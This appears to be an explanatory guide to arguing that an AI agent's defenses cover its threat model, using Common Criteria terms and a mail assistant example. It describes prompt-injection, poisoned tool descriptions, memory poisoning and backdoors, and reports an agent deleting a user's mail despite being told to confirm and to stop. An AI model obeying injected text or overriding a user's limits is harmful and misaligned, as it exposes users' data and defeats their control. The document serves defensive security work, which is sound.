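# How to argue that an AI agent's defenses cover its threat model

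## What a coverage argument claims, and the Common Criteria terms for it

A coverage argument is a case that a set of defenses, together with stated assumptions, counters every threat in a stated threat model. People who buy or review software for building AI agents seldom receive one. They usually get a list of mitigations (an input filter, a sandbox, a confirmation step before risky actions) and a list of threats elsewhere in the documentation. Even if both lists are accurate, the reader has no reason to believe that the mitigations counter the threats, because nothing connects each threat to the mitigations meant to stop it or explains why they would be enough.

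Buyers of firewalls, smart cards and operating systems had the same difficulty long before agents existed, so governments developed the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. An agent maker can use its structure without applying for a certificate, and most of its vocabulary applies to agents with small changes.

### Agents, frameworks and prompt injection

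*Cybersecurity of AI agents* (2026), a guide from Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, defines an AI agent as an information system that uses AI models and tools to act automatically for a user. An agent's three main components are a foundation model (usually a large language model), prompts, and tools. Tools may fetch data, change things in other systems, or call other agents. Traficom distinguishes agents from conversational assistants, which need a person to guide them at every turn. An agent chains actions together by responding to the results of its own earlier steps.

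An assistant that handles a user's mail and calendar is an agent in Traficom's sense, even though it is called an assistant. When the user asks it to find a time to meet a supplier, it reads the recent correspondence, checks the calendar, writes an invitation and sends it.

The model in such a system only produces text. The agent framework is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and runs its actions. When the model's output is a request to send an email, the framework reads the request, applies any checks the maker built in, calls the mail server and returns the result to the model. A limit that has to hold even when the model goes wrong must therefore be enforced outside the model, usually in the framework.

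Prompt injection is a model failure that matters especially here. It happens when the model treats text in material the agent reads as an instruction. Traficom lists it first among typical threats to AI systems. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the morning's mail, and one message, from a stranger, might have a line under the signature telling the agent to find the latest letter from the bank and forward it to a given address. The user's request and the stranger's line both reach the model as text, and the model may act on either. If it acts on the stranger's, the framework receives a well-formed request from an agent that has permission to send mail, and sends the letter. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or have access to the user's machine.

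### The parts of the model

The general model in Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) starts with an owner who must defend a decision to expose something valuable to risk. The owner needs to show that the security controls would counter the threats if they worked as their developers claim, and that they do work that way. Many owners lack the expertise to judge either point and don't want to take the developers' word for it, so they order an evaluation.

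The target of evaluation is the product, or part of a product, being evaluated. Everything outside it is the operational environment. The maker of the mail assistant might define the target as the framework's own code, including its permission checks and its mail and calendar tools, and leave the mail server and the user's laptop in the environment.

The evaluation documents then give a security problem definition, which contains threats, organizational security policies and assumptions. A threat is an adverse action that a threat agent performs on an asset. (A threat agent is an attacker or other source of harm; "agent" here does not mean an AI agent.) In the example, a stranger who can write to the user is the threat agent, the user's private messages are the asset, and getting them sent to an outside address is the adverse action. A policy is a rule that the deploying organization or a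 regulator imposes, such as a company ban on mailing payroll data. An assumption is a condition that the environment must meet for the product to work securely, for instance that nobody else uses the laptop while the user is logged in.

The standard treats this problem definition as axiomatic, so the evaluation does not examine how the author arrived at it. A note adds that the usefulness of the results depends strongly on the definition's quality. For agents, this is probably the method's most serious limit, because evaluators can confirm that the defenses fully address a problem definition that omits an important attack.

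Security objectives state the intended solution briefly in natural language. Objectives for the target describe what the product itself must achieve, such as "mail content reaches only approved recipients." Objectives for the operational environment describe what everyone and everything else must achieve, such as "administrators make sure that only the user can edit the list of approved recipients." Evaluators check correctness only for the product and assume that the environment meets its objectives. The standard's practical reasons for this include the cost of checking everything and the chance that another evaluation has already covered a neighboring component. The author must also link the objectives to the threats and justify the links.

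Security functional requirements restate the product's objectives in standard wording from the catalogue in Part 2 of the standard. Using this wording forces the author to be precise and lets a buyer compare two products whose makers describe the same thing differently. One catalogue entry requires the product to authenticate each user before doing anything else on that user's behalf. An author can make the entry more specific, for example by requiring a username and password.

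If the catalogue has no suitable requirement, the author may write a new one, provided that it is clear and unambiguous and that someone can show systematically whether a product meets it. These conditions are hard to meet for agents. The requirement "The mail tool refuses any address that is not on the approved list" meets them easily, since a tester can read the code and try addresses. "The model ignores instructions found in mail" hardly meets them, because nobody can list every way of phrasing an instruction, and a model that resists every phrasing tested may still follow another.

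Security assurance requirements specify what evidence the developer must supply and what the evaluators do to examine the product, which can include testing it, studying its design and checking the physical security of the place where the developer builds it. According to a note in the Common Criteria, these requirements play no role in covering the security problem, so more testing cannot make up for a missing defense. The examination should still suit the problem. The standard's example of a mismatch is a document that names very capable attackers but requires little or no vulnerability analysis.

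A maker collects all of this for one product in a security target. A protection profile has the same kind of content for a class of products and leaves the implementation open. Groups of customers or technical communities can write a profile, and a maker's security target can then claim conformance to it. This matters to a buyer because the maker chose the threats in a security target that follows no profile. A shared profile for AI systems has so far only been proposed.

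### Sufficiency and correctness

Under the standard, if the product satisfies its functional and assurance requirements and the environment achieves its objectives, there is assurance that the security problem is solved, meaning that all threats are countered, all policies are enforced and all assumptions are upheld.

Let *F* stand for "the product satisfies all its functional requirements", *E* for "the environment achieves all its objectives", and *T* for "the product and its environment counter every stated threat". Sufficiency is the claim that *F* and *E* together imply *T*. Correctness, for the product, is the claim that *F* is true. Concluding *T* also requires *E*, and a Common Criteria evaluation provides no evidence for *E*. The buyer has to secure *E* by other means, such as choosing a separately evaluated firewall or writing penalties into administrators' contracts (both examples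 are from the standard).

The evidence for *F* is also a matter of degree. Meeting the assurance requirements makes exploitable vulnerabilities less likely, and how much confidence this gives depends on which requirements the author chose.

The two halves of the argument, sufficiency and correctness, fail in different ways. Suppose the mail assistant's recipient check works as documented, and the mail tool rejects every address that is not on the list. The calendar tool, however, can send an invitation with a free-text description to anyone, so an injected instruction can make the agent send out the bank's letter in an invitation. The recipient check was correct, but the set of mitigations was insufficient. Now suppose the maker extends the rule to invitations. The rule as written would stop the attack, but the code compares display names instead of addresses, so an attacker who adopts an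 approved colleague's name gets past the check. This is a failure of correctness. The maker could not have found the calendar gap by testing the mail tool harder, or the display-name bug by reasoning about threats and rules on paper.

A good test score for one mitigation is therefore evidence only about correctness. A filter that catches nearly all injected instructions in a benchmark may still be the wrong defense for half the listed threats.

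In the standard, to "counter" a threat means to eradicate or mitigate it. Removing the agent's ability to send mail would count, and so would making an attack less likely to succeed, or detecting every successful attack early enough to act on it. "All threats are countered" can therefore be true even if some attacks could still succeed, so a useful argument includes a description of what remains of each threat after mitigation.

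### Assurance levels

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a predefined package of assurance requirements. The German standards institute DIN lists seven levels, from "functionally tested" (EAL1) to "formally verified design and tested" (EAL7). A higher level requires a more thorough examination of the security target's claims, but it doesn't require the product to have more defenses or address more threats.

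AVA_VAN is the part of the assurance requirements that deals with vulnerability analysis. Its grades, 1 to 5, indicate how much work evaluators did to establish the product's resistance to attack. The standard measures attackers by "attack potential", the effort an attack takes, which depends on factors such as expertise, resources, motivation and the window of opportunity. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) governs the EU's certification scheme, in which grades 1 and 2 correspond to the label "substantial" and grades 3 to 5 to "high".

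An evaluation assurance level (EAL) doesn't mean much without the protection profile it goes with. Combitech's *Current certifications*, a product listing, has two entries for the same pair of Kyocera office printers. One gives EAL2 and names an IEEE protection profile, and the other gives EAL1 and names a different profile for printers and copiers. A buyer would have to read both profiles to learn which one addresses the threats in their own office, because comparing the levels would only lead them to the EAL2 entry.

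### The same terms for an agent

The table matches the standard's terms to those that agent makers use.

| Common Criteria | Agent | Mail and calendar assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Security problem definition | Threat model, with policies and assumptions | A stranger's message causes the agent to send private mail to an outside address |
| Security objective for the target | Property | Mail content reaches only approved recipients |
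| Security functional requirement | Exact rule for the framework | The mail and calendar tools refuse any address not on the approved list |
| Mechanism that meets a functional requirement | Mitigation | The code that compares each address with the list |
| Security objective for the environment | Deployment condition | Administrators make sure that only the user can edit the list |
| Security assurance requirement | Required test or review | Testers who know how the check works try to get around it |

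A published list of mitigations fills only the mechanisms row, so a reader cannot tell what rule each mechanism is supposed to enforce or which property depends on it. Makers also tend to mix the rows. For example, the same list can include "sandboxed execution", which is a mechanism, and "no data exfiltration", which is a property.

### Origin and current edition

The governments in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement developed the standard, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC then published it as ISO/IEC 15408. For the 2022 edition, ISO and IEC went first. The two 2022 versions have the same content, according to Common Criteria's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025). Members of the arrangement recognize each other's certificates. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page, a developer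 hires a testing laboratory, and a national certification body oversees the work and publishes the result. The Canadian agency warns against judging risk by such an assessment alone.

The newest text is the 2026 edition. ISO/IEC (2026) published Part 5, which contains the EALs, in April and Part 1 in May. For Part 1, ISO/IEC (2026) list the main changes as revised terminology, adjusted rules on conformance to packages and on profile modules, and corrections. The sequence of problem definition, objectives and requirements is unchanged.

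Certification still uses the 2022 edition, as far as the published rules show. The EU regulation defines "Common Criteria" as that edition, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the scheme in December 2025 without changing that definition. The EU also allows certificates under the older version 3.1, revision 5, until 31 December 2027. The international arrangement is stricter about new evaluations. It closed version 3.1 to them after 30 June 2024, according to a testing laboratory's summary, atsec's *CC:2022 & CEM:2022 Transition Policy* (2023). The exception is evaluations that take all their requirements from a protection profile, which may start until the end of 2026. These transition rules predate the 2026 edition, so a maker who wants a certificate should ask the certification body whether they have changed.

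In March 2026 CCUF (2026), the Common Criteria users' forum, complained that evaluators had to consult 263 pages of errata alongside the 2022 text, and asked for the revised edition as soon as possible. In late May DSC iTC (2026), a group that maintains a profile for security components, was still rewording requirements to match those errata.

The working group responsible for the standard, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), reported in March that it was studying products, including cloud services and AI, that may not fit the existing idea of a target of evaluation, which assumes an IT product on the customer's premises. The group has also started a project, ISO/IEC 26160, to extend the standard to AI functionality, and is drafting a table of attack potential for deep learning, though mainly for image recognition. An agent whose model runs on another company's servers raises both the cloud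 problem and the AI problem, and for now its maker has to decide and state where the product ends.

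## Stating the threats and the properties to be defended

Many threat lists for agents only name techniques. The term "prompt injection" describes how an attack works, but not who attacks, what the agent then does or what the user loses. Two reviewers can therefore agree that prompt injection belongs on the list and still disagree about whether a recipient check counters it. A coverage argument needs threats stated precisely enough to settle such questions.

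### From assets to properties

The maker begins by listing the assets, meaning whatever the user would mind losing or losing control of. For the mail and calendar assistant, these are the mailbox, the calendar, the credentials that the framework uses to log in to the mail server, and the user's reputation, since the assistant writes to other people on the user's behalf. The assistant's memory, a store of notes that the framework keeps between sessions and adds to the model's input, is also an asset. It helps to write down what makes each asset valuable, because Common Criteria defines an adverse action by its effect on the properties that give an asset its value. A mailbox is valuable largely because it is private and a calendar because it is accurate, so copying the mailbox and altering the calendar are both adverse actions.

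The maker next lists who or what could do harm. The standard's examples of threat agents include not only attackers but also users, computer processes and accidents, which makers easily overlook. The list can therefore include a model that does damage when nobody is attacking it. The standard suggests describing threat agents by their expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. For a mail assistant, opportunity deserves the most care, because a stranger needs only the user's address to put text in front of the model.

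The maker then combines the two lists into sentences, each with a threat agent, an adverse action and an asset. For example, "A stranger sends an email that makes the assistant forward private mail to an outside address" is a complete threat, while "data leakage" is incomplete because it has no threat agent and no action that a defense could block.

The last step is to write, for each threat, a property that would be false if the threat succeeded. Anyone who shows that the property always holds has then shown that the threat never succeeds. Checking each property this way catches wording that is too weak. For example, "The mail tool sends only to approved addresses" can stay true while the calendar tool sends a private letter to an unapproved recipient in an invitation. "Mail content reaches only approved recipients" is strong enough because it would be false in that case.

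### Six threats to a mail and calendar assistant

The assistant in the running example reads all the user's incoming mail, including meeting invitations. It can send mail and change the calendar, it keeps a memory, and it uses third-party tools, such as one that books meeting rooms.

| | Threat agent | Adverse action | Asset | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A stranger who can email the user | An email makes the assistant send mailbox content outside | Private mail | Mail content reaches only approved recipients |
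| T2 | A stranger who can email the user | An email makes the assistant take an action that the user did not request | Mailbox, calendar, good name | No email causes an action that the user did not request |
| T3 | The maker of a third-party tool, or someone who has tampered with it | The tool's description or results misdirect the assistant | Anything the assistant can reach | A third-party tool gets only the data that the user's request calls for, and its text causes no action outside that request |
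| T4 | Anyone whose text the assistant reads | Injected text enters memory and acts in a later session | Memory, and anything the assistant can reach | No text stored from mail or a tool causes an unrequested action in a later session |
| T5 | A tool process | It reads stored credentials | Credentials | A tool process can read no stored credential except its own |
| T6 | The model, with no attacker | It exceeds the user's instructions | Mailbox, calendar, good name | The assistant acts only within the user's instructions |

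T1 and T2 overlap, since sending out the bank's letter is usually an action the user did not request. T1 needs its own entry because it can also succeed through an action the user did request. For example, the user may ask for a reply to a stranger's inquiry and approve the stranger's address, but injected text in the inquiry can make the assistant paste the bank's letter into the reply. T1's property must count this as a violation, so "approved" must mean approved for that content. A list of approved addresses does not enforce this, so the maker has to either strengthen the defense or state that it does not cover this case.

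The property for T2 depends on what counts as a request. A user who asks the assistant to sort out Thursday's calendar has not said which meetings it may move. The maker has to choose a definition that a tester can apply to the record of a run, for example that the user named the action or confirmed it beforehand.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes one form of T3 that uses a server for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. The server looks legitimate but has hidden instructions in its tool descriptions. A model reads those descriptions to decide which tool to call, so the attack can work even if the assistant never calls the tool.

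For T4, Chu points to MINJA, a 2025 attack that planted entries in agents' memory through ordinary queries and succeeded in 98.2% of attempts. That figure measures whether the text got into memory, not whether it later did harm. A maker might prefer a simpler property for T4, such as "memory holds only entries that the user approved." A tester could check it easily, but it fails the test above because a user may approve a harmless-looking note that later acts as an instruction. The simpler property can still serve as a rule for the framework, but the maker then has to argue separately that the rule is enough.

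T5 is a more conventional threat. It can occur without the model misbehaving, and a tester can check the property by running a process with the tool's permissions and trying to open the other credentials.

T6 covers cases such as an assistant canceling a client meeting because the user asked for some free time on Friday. A filter for injected text cannot help here, because the request came from the user. Similarly, an assistant told to stop asking so many questions might switch off its own confirmation step, if the framework allows it. An assistant with T6's property would also have T2's, since it would never act on a stranger's wishes. It still makes sense to keep both, because a maker may have good evidence for T2's narrower property and little for T6's broader one.

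### The Windows 2000 certificate

A maker could follow all these steps and still leave out an important threat. A Common Criteria evaluation would not reveal the omission, because it takes the problem definition as given. Evaluators do not test the assumptions either, although Common Criteria notes that evaluating a security target helps to detect unrealistic ones. The certificate for Windows 2000 shows how much a certified product's problem definition can leave out.

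In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had earned an EAL4 certificate for "the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system" (Microsoft, 2002). The company had spent three years and millions of dollars on the certification, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). Microsoft did not tell buyers in the announcement what kind of environment the certificate assumed.

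That presumption came from a protection profile, NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), whose requirements went back to a 1985 US Defense Department standard. NSA considered this level of protection appropriate for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from "inadvertent or casual" attempts to breach security. It did not intend the profile for determined, well-funded attackers. NSA also assumed that users would cooperate in a benign environment, and that every other system the product communicated with would be under the same management and security policy.

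NSA also listed no threats. It derived the security objectives from three organizational policies: only authorized users may enter the system, they may see only what they need to know, and they are accountable for their actions. In the profile's section "Complete Coverage - Threats", NSA wrote only one sentence, explaining that there are no explicit threats to cover. The claim that every threat is countered is trivially true when no threats are listed. The 2022 edition of the standard still allows a profile with policies and no threats.

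SAIC's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) added nine threats. SAIC prepared the document for Microsoft, and SAIC's laboratory also carried out the evaluation. In seven of the threats, the threat agent is an unauthorized user who, for instance, tampers with the audit records or gets in as an administrator. The other two concern data left behind when storage passes from one user to the next, and a hostile party that imitates the login process to collect passwords. None involves an authorized user opening a hostile file or message. SAIC also excluded email services, web-based applications and firewall functions from the evaluation, and kept the profile's assumptions about cooperative users and common management.

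Hostile files and messages mattered because Windows gave a program the same access as the user who ran it. When a program tried to open a file, Windows checked the file's permissions against that user's identity. If a user opened a malicious program that arrived by email, it could therefore read everything the user could read, even if the access checks worked exactly as the evaluators had found.

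NIAP, the US government partnership that oversaw the evaluation, confirmed SAIC's findings and the claim of conformance to the profile in its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002). NIAP expected customers to use the system in "a relatively benign environment," but added that users might try to get around the security controls. That is hard to reconcile with the assumption that users would cooperate.

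Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on operating-system security at Johns Hopkins University, soon published a much-cited criticism, *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2002). He translated the profile into plain English as "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail," and don't install software from a developer you cannot trust completely. His main argument was that an assurance level expresses confidence that a product meets some set of requirements, so it is useless to a buyer who does not know what those requirements are. For example, a program that very reliably paints the screen red could earn EAL4 and be no good to a customer who needs a black screen.

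Shapiro conceded that this was the most complete operating-system profile then standardized and that commercial Unix systems met no better one. Shapiro was also building a rival research system, EROS, which he expected to reach EAL7 eventually. NSA had written of a "moderate level of risk" to the assets, an apparent counterargument. In a mailing-list post, *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) advised reading "moderate" as "low" because the term dated from a time when computers were not routinely online.

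Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, defended the evaluation but agreed that the profile's requirements could not protect a system connected to the Internet, and asked who had ever said that they could. Jarvis argued that buyers have to work out their own needs and check them against the security target, and that the standard is not to blame if they compare products by EAL alone. Jarvis also corrected Shapiro's claim that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all, since the evaluation method requires evaluators to examine a sample of the code. But the sample is evidence of correctness, and examining more code would not have added a threat to the list.

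Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) took the certificate to mean that Windows was "securable" if administrators patched and configured it as evaluated. This reading is fair, but it was of limited use to an office that ran Microsoft's email services on the same machines, because the evaluated configuration did not include them. Microsoft's chief technical officer, Craig Mundie, stressed that the company had also submitted its process for finding and patching flaws. That process fixes defects in what a product already does, but it cannot make up for a threat that nobody considered.

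Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 earned EAL4 certificates in 2005, again under NSA's profile. In a comment on Schneier's *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification* (2005), Ray Potter, who had run a vendor's certification program, pointed out that many government customers required this profile and argued that Microsoft should not be blamed for meeting their requirement. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quoted the condition about a single management domain and advised readers to keep it in mind when judging the certificates.

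So the two sides largely agreed on the facts and disagreed about who should have noticed the limits. Buyers could have found them in the security target, which was 121 pages long. The missing threat was not rare. The issue of the RISKS forum that reprinted Shapiro also included a report that Britain's Home Office had detected around 2,500 attacks involving viruses that year, and that one virus had spread to 500 computers at the Department for International Development.

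### The same omission in an agent

If the maker of the mail assistant adopted the nine threats in the Windows security target, the assistant would identify its user, protect its logs from tampering and clear data between users. An evaluator could truthfully report that it countered every stated threat. T1 would still succeed, because the user is properly logged in, the assistant has permission to read and send mail, and the log accurately records the theft.

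An agent maker also has less excuse for the omission than NSA had. An office could have run Windows 2000 on a closed network with trusted staff, but a mail assistant's job is to read text from strangers, so assuming that text is benign contradicts the product's purpose. A buyer can check in a few minutes whether the threat model includes the people who write what the agent reads. If it doesn't, the coverage argument applies only to an assistant that reads trusted text, whatever the assurance level.

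### Arguing that the list is complete

A maker can show that a threat list is complete relative to stated assets, entry points and actions, though nobody can prove that it contains every possible threat. An entry point is any place where text or data from outside reaches the agent. The mail assistant has at least six: message text, attachments, invitations, tool descriptions, tool results and memory. The five assets above, these six entry points and four kinds of action (sending mail, changing the calendar, calling a third-party tool, writing to memory) give 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 combinations, many of which take only a moment to check. For each one, the maker asks whether input arriving at that entry point could lead to that action and harm that asset, and records either a threat number or a reason why not.

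T1 and T2 leave a gap because their threat agent is a stranger, but an attacker could also send messages from a colleague's hijacked account. The maker can widen the threat agent to anyone who can email the user, or state that hijacked accounts are out of scope.

The method misses entry points that the maker does not recognize as such. It is also weak on harm that takes several steps. Chu observes that a combination of authorized actions can harm an agent's user even when none of them is harmful alone. For example, the assistant might copy details from the bank's letter into a calendar entry as a reminder, then share the calendar with a guest a week later, and no single row of the table would show a problem.

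Public catalogues help the maker find attacks it has not thought of. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of web-security risks, publishes a list for agentic applications, and the research organization MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. For each entry, the maker notes which threat it matches or why it does not apply. A general catalogue does not cover the peculiarities of one product, such as a calendar tool that sends free text to anyone, and new attacks take time to appear in it.

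Classifying threats by type of attack causes another problem, which Chu finds in existing security taxonomies generally. "Adversarial inputs" may include both a mathematically optimized disturbance of a model's input and a poisoned document that ends up in an agent's memory. The first requires a defense in the model and the second requires one in the memory system, so a developer who marks the category as covered after addressing only one has missed the other. Chu's survey maps OWASP and ATLAS entries to parts of an agent, which may help with this problem.

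The third check compares the list of threats with recorded incidents. For every published case involving a similar agent, the maker identifies the listed threat that describes it, or adds one if none does. Incidents are good evidence that a threat is real, but somebody has to notice and publish them. Chu describes a document, found in a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's memory and changes its behavior weeks later, with no visible anomaly at either point. An attack like that may never be recorded. Chu calls this a production incident but does not name the deployment, so it is better to treat it as a plausible attack than as a documented case.

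### Where research has found attacks but no defenses

Chu's survey can also serve as a check on a threat list, since it sorts 116 papers published between 2021 and April 2026 by the part of the agent concerned and by how long the attack takes. The seven layers are the foundation model, cognition, memory, tool execution, coordination among several agents, the ecosystem of outside suppliers, and governance, which includes alignment. There are four time classes:

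- instantaneous attacks, which take effect within one call to the model
- session-persistent attacks, which last for one session
- cross-session attacks, which write something to memory and act later
- attacks below the level of sessions, which either sit in the model's weights or training data or have no distinct payload at all

Layers and time classes form a grid of 28 cells. Chu found no defense for seven of them, and three of those seven contain documented attacks. The undefended cells include cross-session attacks on the foundation model and on the ecosystem, and attacks below the session level on tool execution and on the ecosystem. Chu assigned papers to cells 144 times, counting some papers in more than one cell. Only 9 of those assignments fall in the three highest layers and two slowest time classes, where Chu considers the threats most severe. None of the benchmarks in the survey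 tests attacks from the two slowest classes, so a maker who wants evidence about T4 will probably have to design the tests.

These counts are rough. Chu coded all the papers alone and doesn't claim that any cell count is accurate to better than plus or minus one paper, so a zero could be a one. The search also left out most vendor advisories, red-team reports and talks at hacker conferences, and companies may use unpublished defenses. At least one cell may be empty mainly because of how Chu defines the cross-session class. It includes only attacks that write to memory, and a foundation model has no memory of its own between sessions.

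The survey also includes a theorem that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack localized at another. If so, the description of each threat should include where the attack happens, since the location determines which defenses could detect it. However, the theorem covers only localized attacks, and the attack in T1 spans several layers. It enters as mail, acts on the model and ends in a call to the mail tool, so a check at the tool can still stop it.

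Comparing the six threats with the grid reveals two more cases for the mail assistant. In one, output from a third-party tool enters memory and affects a later session, which combines T3 with T4. This case probably belongs in the cross-session cell of the ecosystem layer, for which Chu found no defense. The maker should state that T4 includes text from tools, and should not expect to find a proven mitigation to copy.

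The other case is a backdoor, which is behavior that someone has trained the model to show when it meets a particular trigger. Chu counts six papers on such attacks, including one on attacks that survive safety training. None of T1 to T6 covers a backdoor, because the threat agent would be the model's supplier or somebody who tampered with its training. The maker of a mail assistant usually gets the model from another company and can hardly inspect it for backdoors. Excluding the threat is probably the honest choice, as long as the exclusion appears beside the threat list and in the sales material, where buyers will see it.

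## Separating what the framework enforces from what it assumes

A maker can limit what the argument covers by leaving backdoors off the threat list. The maker must also decide which parts of the system the argument has to prove something about. Common Criteria requires a security target to state the physical and logical scope of the target of evaluation. Any part of the product outside that scope belongs to the operational environment.

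Evaluators do not test assumptions, so an author may make them only about the environment, not the target. For example, if the recipient check is part of the target, the author may not assume that nobody can get around it, because the evaluation is supposed to test that.

A maker can therefore make the argument easier by moving a troublesome part of the product outside the evaluation. The standard permits this but warns against presenting the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole product.

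An instruction to an agent's model can look like a rule the framework enforces, but relying on it assumes the model will obey. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting." The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. The model could ignore her instruction, but a confirmation step in the framework would have held back each deletion until she answered.

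### Where each part of an agent belongs

The maker has to show that each part inside the boundary behaves as claimed. For a part outside, the maker may assume something about its behavior or assume nothing, in which case the properties have to hold whatever that part does. Security engineers call a part "untrusted" when they assume nothing about it, even if they don't expect it to misbehave.

The language model is the hardest part to place. One reason to put it inside is that the customer buys a single product, and a mail assistant without a model does nothing. T6, the threat that the assistant exceeds the user's instructions, also depends mostly on the model. And models have become much better at resisting injected instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes results from an outside tester, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times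 each against coding agents. On average, 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models without additional safeguards, compared with 19% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. But the testers used attacks tuned to an older Anthropic model, so the figures don't show how the newer models would fare against attacks designed for them. A tester also can't determine whether a model "ignores instructions found in mail," so a maker who puts the model inside needs a requirement that can be tested.

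Under the standard, if evaluators cannot get the evidence to evaluate a third-party component, the component is treated as part of the environment, and the author adds the objective that it works as intended. This rule seems to fit a language model rented from another company, but applying it would remove most of T1 and T2 from the argument, because a model that works as intended does not follow strangers' instructions.

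Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, argue for treating the model as untrusted. They compare the model to the user of an operating system and the framework to the kernel, the core program that controls what each user may open. An operating system should stay secure even if a user falls for a phishing message, and a framework should enforce its rules even when an attacker controls what the model writes. Given the volume of published attacks, they consider it infeasible for the foreseeable future to make models resist all such manipulation. The drawback of relying on the framework is that it can't guarantee some properties. For example, it can block mail to an unapproved address but can't determine whether the user would have wanted Tuesday's meeting moved.

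Untrusted is still the best choice for the mail assistant, because the defenses against T1 and T5 then consist of code that a tester can examine. For T6, the framework can guarantee only part of the defense, such as "no deletion without a confirmation," and the maker should list the rest as uncovered.

Third-party tools should also be treated as untrusted. T3 names the maker of such a tool as a threat agent, so the assistant's maker cannot consistently assume that the tools work as intended. According to Pirch and colleagues, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. Skills are add-ons that teach an agent new tasks. The framework code that calls a tool and limits what data it gets belongs inside, as do the mail and calendar tools that the assistant's maker wrote. If a room-booking tool ships with the assistant but somebody else wrote it,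 buyers will still assume it is part of the product, so the assistant's maker should either evaluate it or tell buyers that it is untrusted.

The host system is usually outside the scope of the argument, because anyone who controls the host can rewrite the framework. A maker who runs the assistant on its own servers could include the host and supply evidence about it.

The target includes the code that reads settings, the values that code accepts and the defaults, because these are the maker's work. It excludes the values chosen by the operator, meaning whoever configures the assistant, such as an employer's administrator or the user on a private account. Under Common Criteria, if the guidance for the target allows several configurations, each must meet the requirements. A maker who documents a "never ask" option as normal use therefore has to show that the properties hold with it switched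 on.

The user is also outside the framework, but the confirmation screen is part of it, so the maker has to show that the screen displays the real recipient and content, and that the framework then performs exactly the action the user approved. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues built a screen of this kind in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). It takes the tool, file and recipient from a recorder of the agent's actual calls instead of from the agent's description. Their design calls for another check if those details change after the review.

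| Part | Position | What the maker assumes about it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework code, the maker's own tools, default settings, confirmation screen | Inside | Nothing; the maker needs evidence |
| Language model | Outside, untrusted | Nothing |
| Third-party tools | Outside, untrusted | Nothing |
| User | Outside | E1: The user reads a confirmation before approving it |
| Operator's settings | Outside | E2: The operator keeps the list of allowed recipients short |
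| Host system | Outside | E3: The host system is not compromised |

### Testing an assumption before relying on it

An evaluation would take E1 to E3 as true, so the maker has to examine them first. For each one, the maker asks who must make it true, whether that party knows this, what happens when it is false, and whether the framework can enforce it or at least detect a violation. If the framework can enforce it, the maker should make it a product requirement so that a tester can check it.

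Whoever administers the machine has to make E3 true. That person probably knows the machine should be secure, but may not know that an agent with access to somebody's mailbox depends on it. If E3 is false, every property can fail, and the framework can't reliably detect the problem because the attacker controls the information it receives. E3 is still a reasonable assumption, and Pirch and colleagues make a similar one, but it should be worded to rule out only compromises that don't come through the agent. In one of their attacks, someone who could only message an agent got it to overwrite its own program files, which could eventually give an attacker control of the whole host. If a listed attacker can use the agent to make an assumption false, that assumption leaves out part of the threat.

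E2 depends on the operator, who may never have heard of it. An injected instruction can send mail to any address on the list, and an entry such as "anyone at this company" may allow thousands of addresses. People have often made a similar kind of list too broad. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half the active command-line users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

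The framework can enforce most of E2. It can refuse entries for whole domains, drop addresses that nobody has used for months, and cap the number of addresses. The cap defines "short" as a number that a tester can check.

### Whether users read what they approve

E1 is the weakest of the assumptions because it depends on users reading the confirmation screen. The framework can show the screen but can't make users read it, and when they don't, an attack that reaches the screen is likely to get through.

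Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if developers rejected dangerous commands three times as often in their own projects, they would still approve most of them.

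Users of a mail assistant are more like the 113 participants in Yan's study, who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Among participants who reviewed each action individually, about 40% of the excessive actions went through. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action such as spending money or deleting something. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but about 60% of the excessive actions went through. Most of their rules were "ask", and they approved most of the resulting requests.

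Fewer prompts did not make these participants stricter, so fatigue is probably not the whole explanation. Some may have read the prompt and been happy with the extra action. That possibility also affects T2. If the maker counts any confirmed action as requested by the user, a careless click turns an attacker's action into a requested one.

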